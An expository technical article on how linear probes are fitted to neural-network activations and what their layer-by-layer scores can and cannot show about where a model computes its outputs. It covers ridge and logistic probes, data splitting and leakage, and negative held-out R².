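# Linear probing as evidence about where neural networks compute their outputs

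## What a linear probe is and what it means to ask where an output is computed

A linear probe is a small linear model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the internal activity of a neural network. The network's own weights do not change while the probe learns. Alain and Bengio (2016) compared such probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In the same years, other groups trained similar classifiers on language networks to test whether they could predict syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. Probing had become one of the main ways of analysing language models by the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*.

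Researchers often fit one probe per layer and plot the scores against depth. A rise in the scores at some layer may suggest that the network computes its answer there, but whether that is right depends a good deal on what "where" means.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), combines the numbers using learned weights, usually applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is the network's hidden activation at that layer.

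Most recent probing concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, symbols) and turns each token into a vector. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, so a hidden activation belongs to a layer and a position. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not replace it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the step for layer k as

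H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁),  Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

where H collects the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens. The attention part mixes information across positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately, so only attention can carry anything from one token to another.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the stream's entries. A linear probe does the same, so the next layer could also extract whatever the probe can, which is much of the probe's appeal.

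For a numerical target, meaning the quantity to predict, the probe is

ŷ = w · h + b

with h the activation, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. For a target with several classes the probe forms one such sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. A target is linearly decodable at a layer if the probe predicts it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The usual score for numerical targets is R², one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the mean scores 0.

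### A network that adds two numbers

Suppose a four-layer transformer receives "a + b =" and must produce the sum at the last position, the equals sign. Layer 1 does nothing relevant to the sum. In layer 2, attention copies a and b into the residual stream at the equals sign, each along its own direction. Layer 3 adds the two copies and writes the sum along a third direction. Layer 4 turns the sum into an output token.

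We then fit a probe for the sum at the equals sign after each layer. After layer 1, the vector there is the same whatever a and b are, so the probe can only predict the mean. After layer 2, the probe's score is perfect, although the network has not added anything yet. The vector now contains copies of a and b, and the probe adds them by giving them equal weight. The jump in the probe's score seems to show where the network does the addition, but it comes one layer too early.

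For this network, "where is the output computed?" has three different answers:

- **Decodability.** The sum first becomes linearly decodable at layer 2.
- **Production.** The layers and positions whose operations make the sum out of its ingredients, its locus of computation, are layer 3 at the equals sign, with layer 2 delivering the ingredients.
- **Dependence.** The final output depends on the positions of a and b until layer 2 has copied from them, and on the equals sign afterwards. Overwrite the vector at b before layer 2 and the output changes, although no probe could find the sum there. Overwrite it after layer 2 and nothing happens.

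A probe directly measures only decodability. Production and dependence are claims about what would happen if some part of the network were different, so researchers have to change that part to test them. One common method is activation patching, in which they replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run and observe the output. A quantity may also be decodable at a site even if no later layer uses it, which is why researchers usually distinguish decodable information from used information.

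### Addition in a real language model

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 layers, on prompts of the form "Calculate: num1+num2 = ". Yan trained a separate linear classifier at each layer to pick the sum from a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, using the last token's activation. Accuracy stayed near baseline in layers 0 to 8, then rose slowly until a sharp increase around layer 16, and settled near 100% from layer 19. Yan also used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation directly into the model's output stage to see which token it would produce. With this method, the correct token first ranked top between layers 23 and 31. The layer at which the sum becomes decodable therefore depends on the decoding method, and a trained probe can decode it several layers earlier than the model's own output stage can.

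In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) intervened on the closely related Llama-3-8B to test where it produces its answer when adding three numbers. In the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over prompts that contain the same token but other operands. This keeps any general preparation for arithmetic but erases what the token had picked up about the particular numbers around it. In the later layers, they cut attention links between tokens. The model still did well when tokens exchanged no operand information in the first fifteen layers, but failed when this was extended to sixteen. Transferring information into the last token in just two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero), was enough for that token to finish the computation alone. The restricted model gave the right answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the full model solved.

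The two studies roughly agree, since the operands arrive at the last token in layers 15 and 16 and the probe's accuracy rises sharply at about the same depth. But Yan's curve starts to climb after layer 8, in a range where Mamidanna and colleagues could block all traffic between tokens with little effect on performance, so the model apparently doesn't need whatever the probes detect there. Neither result identifies a single layer that does the adding, because the intervention still lets the last token compute at any layer from 15 to the end. The comparison is also loose because one study used the instruction-tuned model with two addends and the other used the base model with three.

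It is easy to mistake where a value can be decoded for where the model computes it. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) fits an "answer probe" at the last token of a query and takes high accuracy at a layer to mean that the reasoning is complete there. By that rule, the addition in the four-layer adder would count as complete before it had started. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds a sharper change across layers for longer sums. Probes for the digit sum of a column stay close to random guessing through the early and middle layers, then improve in a single step at layer 24, where the error in decoding the carry also drops. The paper cautiously concludes that the model resolves digit sums and carries simultaneously. The measurements show that both become decodable at the same layer, but this does not establish that the model also computes them together.

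### Why scores rise although no layer adds information

One might suppose that a rising curve shows information about the answer building up. In a network that receives nothing except its input, this cannot happen. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of Claude Shannon's information theory, covers any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y. It states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

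where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the target, Y all the activations of one layer and Z all those of the next. The next layer can hold at most as much information about the target as the present one. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives the counterpart for R²: no probe of a deterministic network can beat the best possible prediction from the full input.

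Alain and Bengio found that deeper layers of image networks gave better probe scores, and acknowledged that this seems at first to contradict the inequality. As an illustration, they compared a photograph of a lion with a dump of hexadecimal digits. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

For language models the inequality seems to be an equality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assumed that the language model BERT never gives two sentences the same activations. Under this assumption the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in GPT-type transformers different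 prompts give different activations even at the last token alone. This holds with probability one over the random initial weights, and it still holds after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model or layer they tested. They reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the activations at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

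In the adding network, the sum is a function of the prompt, so activations that determine the prompt also determine the sum. The Shannon information about the sum would therefore be at its maximum at every depth. (The four-layer adder, whose first layer leaves the equals sign untouched, is a hand-built exception of the kind the theorem allows.) In this strict sense, even the transfer of operands to the last token mostly strengthens traces already there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the last-token activations of any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, though part of that growth may only reflect larger activations overall. If a probe fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 19, the information changed in form, not amount, between those layers.

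### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that reflects such changes of form. Their example is a message encrypted with the RSA cipher under a known public key. With unlimited computation, the plain text can be recovered from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, such as an opponent's plans. But the encrypted text is almost useless to a reader with limited computing power, so decrypting it creates information that this reader can use.

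The definition starts from a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor takes a value of X, or nothing at all, and returns a probability distribution for Y. V must also permit ignorance: for any distribution that one of its members can return, some member returns that distribution whatever X is. The surprise of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that it gave to the true value. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any member of V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

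I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds. For example, if t decrypts X and V is a set of language-processing functions, I_V(t(X) → Y) is greater than I_V(X → Y), which is close to zero. I_V is never negative, because the best predictor in V can always ignore X, but an estimate from a probe fitted to a finite sample and scored on new data can be negative.

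Usable information ties directly to the score of a numerical probe. Let V be the predictors that return a Gaussian distribution with variance fixed at ½, centred on a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant. The surprise at a value y is then (y − prediction)² + ½ log π. The second term cancels in the subtraction. Without the activations the best prediction is the mean, and its average squared error is the variance of the target T. Writing MSE for the mean squared error of the best linear predictor,

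I_V(h → T) = Var(T) − MSE = Var(T) × (1 − MSE / Var(T)) = R² × Var(T)

Choosing another fixed variance would only rescale the result. The target has the same variance at every layer, so R² is proportional to linearly usable information across layers.

Suppose layer 3 of the toy network multiplies a and b instead of adding them, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After layer 2, the vector at the equals sign contains both numbers, and so contains one bit of Shannon information about their product. But the product is uncorrelated with a and with b, so the best linear prediction is always zero and R² is 0. After layer 3 writes the product, R² is 1, though the vector still contains one bit of information about it. The curve jumps at the layer that computes the product, whereas for addition it jumped one layer before the one that computes the sum, because a linear probe can add but cannot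 multiply.

Researchers disagree about how far to restrict the probe. Pimentel and colleagues argued that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, one should always use the strongest probe available, because a weaker one gives a looser estimate. They allowed that people who prefer simple probes may care about ease of extraction instead, but thought nobody had defined it precisely, with Xu and colleagues as a possible exception. *Conditional probing* (2021) adopted V-information to measure ease of extraction, because any reversible transformation of the input leaves mutual information unchanged. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) computes V-information layer by layer in language models, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a broader theory of what observers with limited computation can learn from data.

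But the result now depends on the chosen kind of probe as well as on the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adds that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice for transformers, because their layers start from weighted sums of the residual stream. But an MLP then applies a nonlinear function to those sums, so it can use information that no linear probe can read. Layer 3 of the multiplying network did this when it took in a and b at a point where the probe for their product scored zero.

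## Collecting activations and fitting the probe

Usable information is defined in terms of the best possible linear predictor, but a researcher has only a probe fitted to a finite number of examples. Two reasonable fitting procedures can produce different probes, with different scores, from the same activations. A reader therefore needs to know how the researchers collected the data and fitted the probes before interpreting a curve of scores.

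### Target, position and site

The first decision is whether the probe should predict the correct answer or the answer the network gives. The choice hardly matters for a model that adds almost without error. But if the model often errs, a probe for the correct answer may do well on prompts the model answered wrongly, and its score then does not reflect the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) probed the open model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people and used the true year as the target, whereas the earlier study it built on had used the year the model gave.

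The experimenter must next choose a token position. To probe for an answer, researchers usually use the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there. To probe for a property of a word or name, they usually use its last token. In models where each token can draw only on earlier ones, this is the only token in the word or name whose vector can contain information from all of it. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used the last token of each word when they probed 25 language models for the word's dictionary form and grammatical inflection.

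The position especially affects the early part of the curve. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) probed for the latitude of places at the last token of their names. In Pythia-2.8B, 97% of the names took up more than one token, so for those names the vector at layer 0 was only the embedding of a final fragment. R² rose from 0.50 there to 0.76 at layer 24. Averaging the input embeddings of all the tokens in a name gave an R² of only 0.52, so most of the rise must come from something the layers do besides using attention to bring in the rest of the name.

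Activations can also be collected from several places in each transformer layer: the residual stream after the layer, the output of its attention part, and the output of its MLP (also called the feed-forward part). The last two contain only what one component adds to the stream. In the four-layer adder, probes for the sum score perfectly on the output of layer 2's attention, which delivers the operands, and on the output of layer 3's MLP, which adds them, but score zero on the output of layer 2's MLP. These scores narrow the search to components that add relevant information to the stream, but they don't distinguish copies of the operands from the sum.

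### Running the network and storing the activations

The researcher then runs the frozen network once over all the prompts and saves the activations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a typical size of 600 prompts, 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, or about 55 million numbers in total. The researcher can use these saved activations to fit a probe at every layer without running the model again. Image networks can have many more activations per layer. Alain and Bengio found a few million features in each of the first layers of Inception v3, enough for a single probe to take up gigabytes, so they fitted their probes to a fixed random subset of the features.

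Small mistakes in preparing the input can change the result. Many models expect a special token at the start of the text, and in one pipeline for Mistral-7B-Instruct, software inserted it twice. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that the probe scored an AUC of 0.534 with the duplicated token. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Removing the extra token changed both the score and which layer scored best. The paper does not interpret the corrected score because it has no estimate of how much the score could vary by chance alone.

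### Splitting the data

Researchers split the examples into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, choose settings such as the penalty using the validation set, and compute the final score once on the test set. Near-copies, such as "37 + 48" and "48 + 37" in a dataset of sums, should go into the same set, but a random split can separate them.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports an extreme case. Its dataset contained two versions of each question, with opposite labels. When a random split separated the two versions between the training and test sets, the test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label, and the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance. Accuracy was 0.56 when both versions were kept in the same set.

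More often the leak raises the score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways of detecting false answers on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. For a small nonlinear probe on a Llama model, the AUC was 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed together, and 0.904 when the split ignored who the questions were about. For a different method on the same model, the AUC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. (The comparison is not quite clean, because the grouped scores came from cross-validation and the others from a single test set.) But *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared grouped and ordinary splits for five models on variants of the same base problems, and found that the scores agreed to within 0.003. Whether it matters that test examples are related to training examples depends on the data and the probe, and is hard to know in advance.

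Removing leakage can erase or reverse one method's lead over another. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared its penalised linear probe with a nonlinear competitor on datasets including one of true and false factual statements. On that dataset, the linear probe led by 1.94 percentage points with a random split, but by only 0.01 points when all statements about the same subject were kept together.

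How widely to define "related" depends on what the probe is meant to show. With a random split, Barenholtz found R² values between 0.48 and 0.89 for the coordinates of places. When he held out one continent at a time, R² was negative for every representation he tried, meaning that the predictions were worse than using the mean coordinates. The probes could place a new town in a region covered by the training set, but the scores from the random split are not evidence of a map that extends to continents missing from that set.

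### Standardising

The numbers in an activation vector can differ a great deal in scale. Many researchers therefore replace each coordinate h by

x = (h − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the training set. The validation and test sets get the same μ and σ. Computing new ones from all the data would let the test examples influence the probe.

Standardising the activations doesn't change the predictions of a linear probe fitted without a penalty, because the weights and the constant can undo it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes this point about linear separability, and notes that most earlier work had trained linear probes on raw activations. Scale does matter when there is a penalty on squared weights. A coordinate ten times smaller than another needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect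 on the prediction, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times larger. Standardising removes this disadvantage.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ can also amplify noise, because σ is close to zero for a coordinate that hardly varies. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) never divides by less than a hundredth of the largest standard deviation. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, drop any hidden unit that is active on fewer than ten training examples. Anyone who wants to use the probe's direction in the network must first divide each weight by its σ to return to the original units.

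### The ridge solution

Let X be the matrix of training activations, with one row per example and one column per coordinate, and let y be the list of target values. Subtract the mean from every column of X and from y. As Emneby and colleagues show, this is equivalent to fitting the constant b without a penalty, so b can be left out of what follows. A ridge probe minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

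−2Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λw = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With several targets, y becomes a matrix Y with one column per target, w becomes a matrix W, and the formula is the same:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Li and Subramani also used it for classification, giving each class a column with a 1 for its members and a 0 for everything else. The predicted class is the one whose column has the highest predicted value.

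Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares, which needs the inverse of XᵀX. If there are more coordinates than examples, this inverse does not exist, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data equally well. When λ is above zero, the matrix that ridge inverts always has an inverse, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, so ridge has exactly one solution.

To see what the penalty does, split X into its singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, known as principal components. S contains a singular value s for each of them, and s² divided by the number of examples is the variance of the activations along that direction. Substituting this into the formula for w, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) does line by line, gives the coefficient along vⱼ:

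sⱼ / (sⱼ² + λ) × (uⱼ · y)

where uⱼ is the matching column of U. Without the penalty the coefficient would be (uⱼ · y) / sⱼ. Dividing one by the other shows that ridge keeps the fraction

sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)

of the unpenalised coefficient. Suppose λ is 10. A direction with s² = 1000 keeps 1000/1010, or 0.99, of its coefficient. A direction with s² = 1 keeps 1/11, or 0.09.

### What a ridge probe can miss

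Now suppose a layer stores the target without noise, but only along the direction with s² = 1. Ordinary least squares would recover it perfectly. The ridge probe's prediction deviates from the mean by only 1/11 as much as the target does, which leaves an error of 10/11 of the target's deviation and an R² of 1 − (10/11)², or about 0.17. If the next layer copied the value to a direction with s² = 100, R² would rise to 0.99 at the same λ. The curve would then make it look as if the next layer had done more to the target than change its scale.

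In this example, a validation set would reveal the problem, because a smaller λ would score better. It's harder when many other directions have just as little variance and contain nothing but noise. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target correlates with it slightly by chance. Emneby and colleagues work out how large a weight ordinary least squares typically gives such a direction:

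|w| ≈ σ_target / (σ_direction × √n)

where n is the number of examples. With 8,000 examples and a target of standard deviation 1, a useless direction with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. The quieter the direction, the more weight it attracts. A ridge penalty of 10 cuts the second weight to about 0.08, but it would cut the weight of a real signal of the same size by the same factor. The penalty cannot distinguish a quiet signal from quiet noise.

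Such cases occur in practice. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) describes a synthetic dataset in which the twelfth principal component was known to matter most, and ridge shrank it nearly to zero. Ridge did the same to two apparently important components of a real dataset. *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) points out that ridge shrinks low-variance components gradually. A related method, principal-component regression, discards them altogether.

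Barenholtz reduced the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-2-7B to their 300 largest principal components before fitting, and R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Very little of what his probes could decode about latitude was therefore in the low-variance directions he discarded. He tested only one kind of target in one model, though, and a network might well store a value differently if it uses that value only briefly in the middle of a calculation.

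### Choosing the penalty

The standard method is to try a grid of values, usually spaced by equal factors, and keep the one with the lowest error on the validation set. This takes little compute for ridge, because a single singular value decomposition gives the solution for every λ, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) shows. A researcher with too little data to set aside a validation set can use leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a probe fitted to all the others. For ridge, one fit is enough to calculate the errors of all these probes.

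Recent studies differ widely in what they try:

| Study | Examples | Split | Penalties | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | words in sentences from six languages | 70% training, 10% validation, 20% test | λ = 0.01 | fixed in advance |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8,192 per target function | 4,096 / 2,048 / 2,048 | 23 values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁷ | lowest validation error |
| Barenholtz | 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures | ready-made training and test sets | 29 values from 10⁻² to 10⁵ | leave-one-out within the training set |
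| Gao and colleagues | six sets of labelled texts | 64% / 16% / 20%, repeated with five random seeds | 100 values from 10⁻²/n to 10⁴/n | highest validation accuracy |

The numbers in the fourth column are not directly comparable. In the ridge formula above, s² grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the same λ shrinks the weights less in a larger dataset. Gao and colleagues average the error over examples instead of summing it, which is why their grid contains n, the size of the training set. Software for logistic probes often takes a parameter C, which is large when the penalty is small. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* gives one grid of values η and converts them to λ = nη for ridge and C = 1/(nη) for logistic probes. With its 4,096 examples, η = 0.01 corresponds to λ of about 41 and C of about 0.024.

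A grid of penalties can also be too narrow. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of networks that process brain recordings, fitted 120 logistic probes and chose each penalty from seven values. For 45 probes, the chosen penalty was the weakest or strongest of the seven. The paper rightly says that this doesn't prove a better value lies outside the grid, but the study did not test a wider grid. A report of a probing experiment should at least state how often the chosen penalty was at the edge of the grid.

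After choosing λ, some researchers refit the probe on the training and validation sets together. Gao and colleagues do this, and reduce λ so that the total penalty stays the same for the larger number of examples. Zhou and colleagues test the chosen probe without refitting it. Either approach is fine as long as the test set isn't used to make any choice, including which layer is best. Gao and colleagues pick that layer by validation accuracy, and Barenholtz picks it by validation within the training set.

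### Logistic probes

When the target has two classes, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and training makes the true labels as probable as possible. Code the classes as y = +1 and y = −1. The loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the probe is right and larger when it is more confident. With more than two classes the softmax function takes the place of this formula. There is no closed solution as there is for ridge, but Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

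If a linear probe can separate the training classes without error, some choice of w and b makes every m positive. Multiplying that w and b by 10 also multiplies every m by 10, which lowers the loss on an example with m = 1 from 0.31 to 0.00005. Larger multiples bring the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero, so there is no best set of weights, and they grow until the solver stops. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² prevents this because, beyond some size, enlarging the weights increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss.

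In probing, the training examples are normally linearly separable. Gao and colleagues checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a linear classifier that made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this as a rough diagnosis, since the solver did not always converge. Perfect separation alone does not show that the network represents the classes, because a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples, even with random labels, if there are no more examples than coordinates.

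The strength of the penalty matters too. Gao and colleagues compared a probe whose penalty they tuned with one whose penalty they fixed at 1/n. Across six models and six datasets, tuning raised the average test accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over all layers and by 3.1 at the best layer. Tuning also made the direction of the weights more stable. When they repeatedly refitted the probe without a fifth of the examples, the median similarity of the directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without, on a scale where 1 means identical.

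Penalised logistic regression is a sensible default for most classification targets. Ridge on zeros and ones is an alternative when there are very many classes, such as the thousands of dictionary forms in Li and Subramani's data, because one matrix formula gives all the weights at once. But ridge treats the labels as quantities, so it penalises a prediction of 1.5 for a true member of a class even though the classification is right. For numerical targets, the choice is between ridge and ordinary least squares. If only prediction matters, ridge with a well-chosen λ is rarely worse, because the grid can include values of λ so small that the two methods give nearly the same result.

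### When the direction itself will be used

Some researchers also treat the probe's weight vector as a direction in activation space and push activations along it to see whether the output changes. For this purpose, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, prefer ordinary least squares. They studied a network that compresses a molecule into 256 numbers and reconstructs it from them, and argue that a penalty may shrink or rotate the direction. They rescale every direction to length 1, which undoes the shrinking but not the rotation. Suppose the unpenalised coefficients along the two directions with s² = 1000 and s² = 1 are both 1, so the weight vector lies at 45° to each. With a penalty of λ = 10, the coefficients become 0.99 and 0.09, and the vector lies only 5° from the first direction.

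Elabid and colleagues started from 50 molecules, moved along the directions fitted without a penalty, and decoded the results. Several properties rose steadily, including polar surface area and the tendency to dissolve in fat. Ridge probes predicted the properties better, with a mean R² of 0.741 compared with 0.707 for ordinary least squares. This gap is puzzling because, with about 635,000 training molecules and only 256 weights, overfitting should lower the R² of ordinary least squares by less than 0.001. Most of the difference probably comes from something other than the penalty.

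Emneby and colleagues recommend the opposite. They replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether Llama-2-7B's prediction moved towards the second person's decade of birth. With the direction from ordinary least squares, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained to make such swaps work reduced it to 6.4. Yet the ordinary least squares probe had fitted the birth years much better, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 on the data used for fitting.

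The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Elabid and colleagues had roughly 2,500 examples per coordinate. Emneby and colleagues had only two, so chance correlations were a far greater problem for them. But the amount of data can't explain all of it, because Emneby and colleagues also tested a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length. This left no sampling noise, yet the unpenalised probe still put its weight on directions that barely affected the output. They therefore suggest choosing the λ that gives the best direction for interventions, which may not be the λ that predicts best.

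## Scoring the probe and why the score can fall below zero

Held-out R², the usual score for numerical targets, compares the probe's errors on new examples with those of always predicting the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the test examples. Here y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean of the target. The score cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, because predictions can be arbitrarily far off. If the predictions typically miss by ten standard deviations of the target, the score is about −99. The documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a standard Python function for computing R², states that the score can be negative.

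A negative R² surprises people who know R² as the share of variance explained, which sounds like a number between 0 and 1. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, point out that this range applies when a model is scored on the same data it was fitted to. On new data, R² can range from minus infinity to 1. Held-out R² is also not the square of a correlation. Predictions that are all too high by the same amount correlate perfectly with the target, but their R² can be far below zero.

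The score also depends on which mean is used as the baseline. Scikit-learn's function uses the mean of the test targets, which isn't available when the probe is fitted. Hawinkel and colleagues prefer to define R² by comparing the probe with a "null model" that is fitted to the same training data and always predicts the training mean. The null model's expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the target, because a mean estimated from n examples has some error of its own. The two versions of R² hardly differ with thousands of examples and a random split, but they can differ a lot when the test set is small or unusual.

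### The best linear probe never scores below zero

Suppose that the training and test examples come from one distribution, and that there are enough of them to find the best possible weights w and constant b. One of the available choices is w = 0 with b equal to the mean of the target T. This probe ignores the activations, and its mean squared error is the variance of T. The best probe does at least as well, so

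R² = 1 − (lowest mean squared error) / Var(T) ≥ 1 − Var(T) / Var(T) = 0

The formula for the best probe's score confirms this. Let c be the list of covariances between the target and each coordinate of the activations, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the best linear probe scores

R² = cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(T)

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the target is uncorrelated with every coordinate.

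The proof holds however the network encodes the target. A nonlinear encoding can therefore lower the best probe's score to zero, as in the network that multiplies a and b, but not below it. The same limit applies to a number that the network stores as a position on a circle. Nonlinearity alone cannot produce a score of −2, so such a score is not a sign that a layer encodes the target nonlinearly.

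The constant b is necessary. Without it, the only fixed prediction a linear probe can make is zero, so it doesn't permit ignorance in the sense of Xu and colleagues. If the target is a year of birth with mean 1900 and standard deviation 60, predicting zero scores −(1900/60)², or about −1,003. The same problem arises when software applies the penalty to b as well as w and λ is large.

### Too few examples

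As the last section explained, chance correlations in a finite training set give a direction unrelated to the target a least-squares weight of about σ_target / (σ_direction × √n). Activations vary along that direction by σ_direction, so the weight moves the prediction by about σ_target / √n and adds about Var(T)/n to the squared error. If there are d such directions, they add about d/n times the target's variance, so R² is near −d/n.

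This estimate is too mild when n is close to d, because the training examples then hardly vary along some directions and least squares can give those directions enormous weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected error for Gaussian activations. If the target is unrelated to the activations and n is at least d + 2, dividing that error by the target's variance gives an expected score of

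R² = −d / (n − d − 1)

When there are fewer examples than coordinates, Belkin and colleagues take the shortest of the weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly. For independent coordinates of equal variance the score is then −n/(d − n − 1). For activations with 768 coordinates, a common size, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Expected R² for an unrelated target |
|---|---|
| 200 | −0.35 |
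| 500 | −1.9 |
| 700 | −10 |
| 767 to 769 | no finite value |
| 800 | −25 |
| 1,000 | −3.3 |
| 2,000 | −0.62 |
| 10,000 | −0.08 |
| 100,000 | −0.008 |

The formulas assume that the mean is known, but estimating b as well changes these values only slightly. Collecting more data can lower the score, which falls as n rises from 200 to 768.

Noise also hides real signals. If the ideal linear probe would score ρ and the rest of the target is independent Gaussian noise, the same theorem gives an expected score of

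1 − (1 − ρ) × (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

With d = 768 and n = 1,000 the last factor is 4.3. A target with ρ = 0.5 scores −1.2, and one with ρ = 0.77 scores about zero. With 10,000 examples, the target with ρ = 0.5 scores 0.46. A negative score from an unpenalised probe on a small dataset is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the target.

The expected score depends on how many directions vary at all, and this number can differ between layers. Suppose two layers contain no linear trace of the target, but activations vary along all 768 directions in the earlier layer and along only 100 in the later one. With 1,000 examples, the expected scores are −3.3 and −0.11. The expected score rises steeply between the two layers, although the target is no more decodable in the later one.

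The formula is exact when the target is independent of the activations, but only approximate when the target depends on them nonlinearly, because the size of the probe's errors then varies with the activations. For example, if h₁ is a standard Gaussian coordinate, the target T = h₁² − 1 is uncorrelated with it, so the ideal score is zero. But T is largest when h₁ is far from zero, and those examples have the most influence on the weight of h₁. For large n, the variance of that weight is five times what it would be for an unrelated target. If there are 767 other coordinates, this makes almost no difference to the expected score. If h₁ is the only coordinate, the expected score is about −5/n, whereas the formula gives about −1/n.

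### Held-out cases unlike the training cases

More examples won't help if the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. The proof assumed a single distribution, and a probe that is best for one distribution may do worse than predicting the mean on another. For this reason, the probes for latitude and longitude scored below zero when Barenholtz held out whole continents.

Two separate effects can lower the score in such a test. The squared error on the test set is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so

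R² = 1 − (variance of errors + (average error)²) / (variance of the target in the test set)

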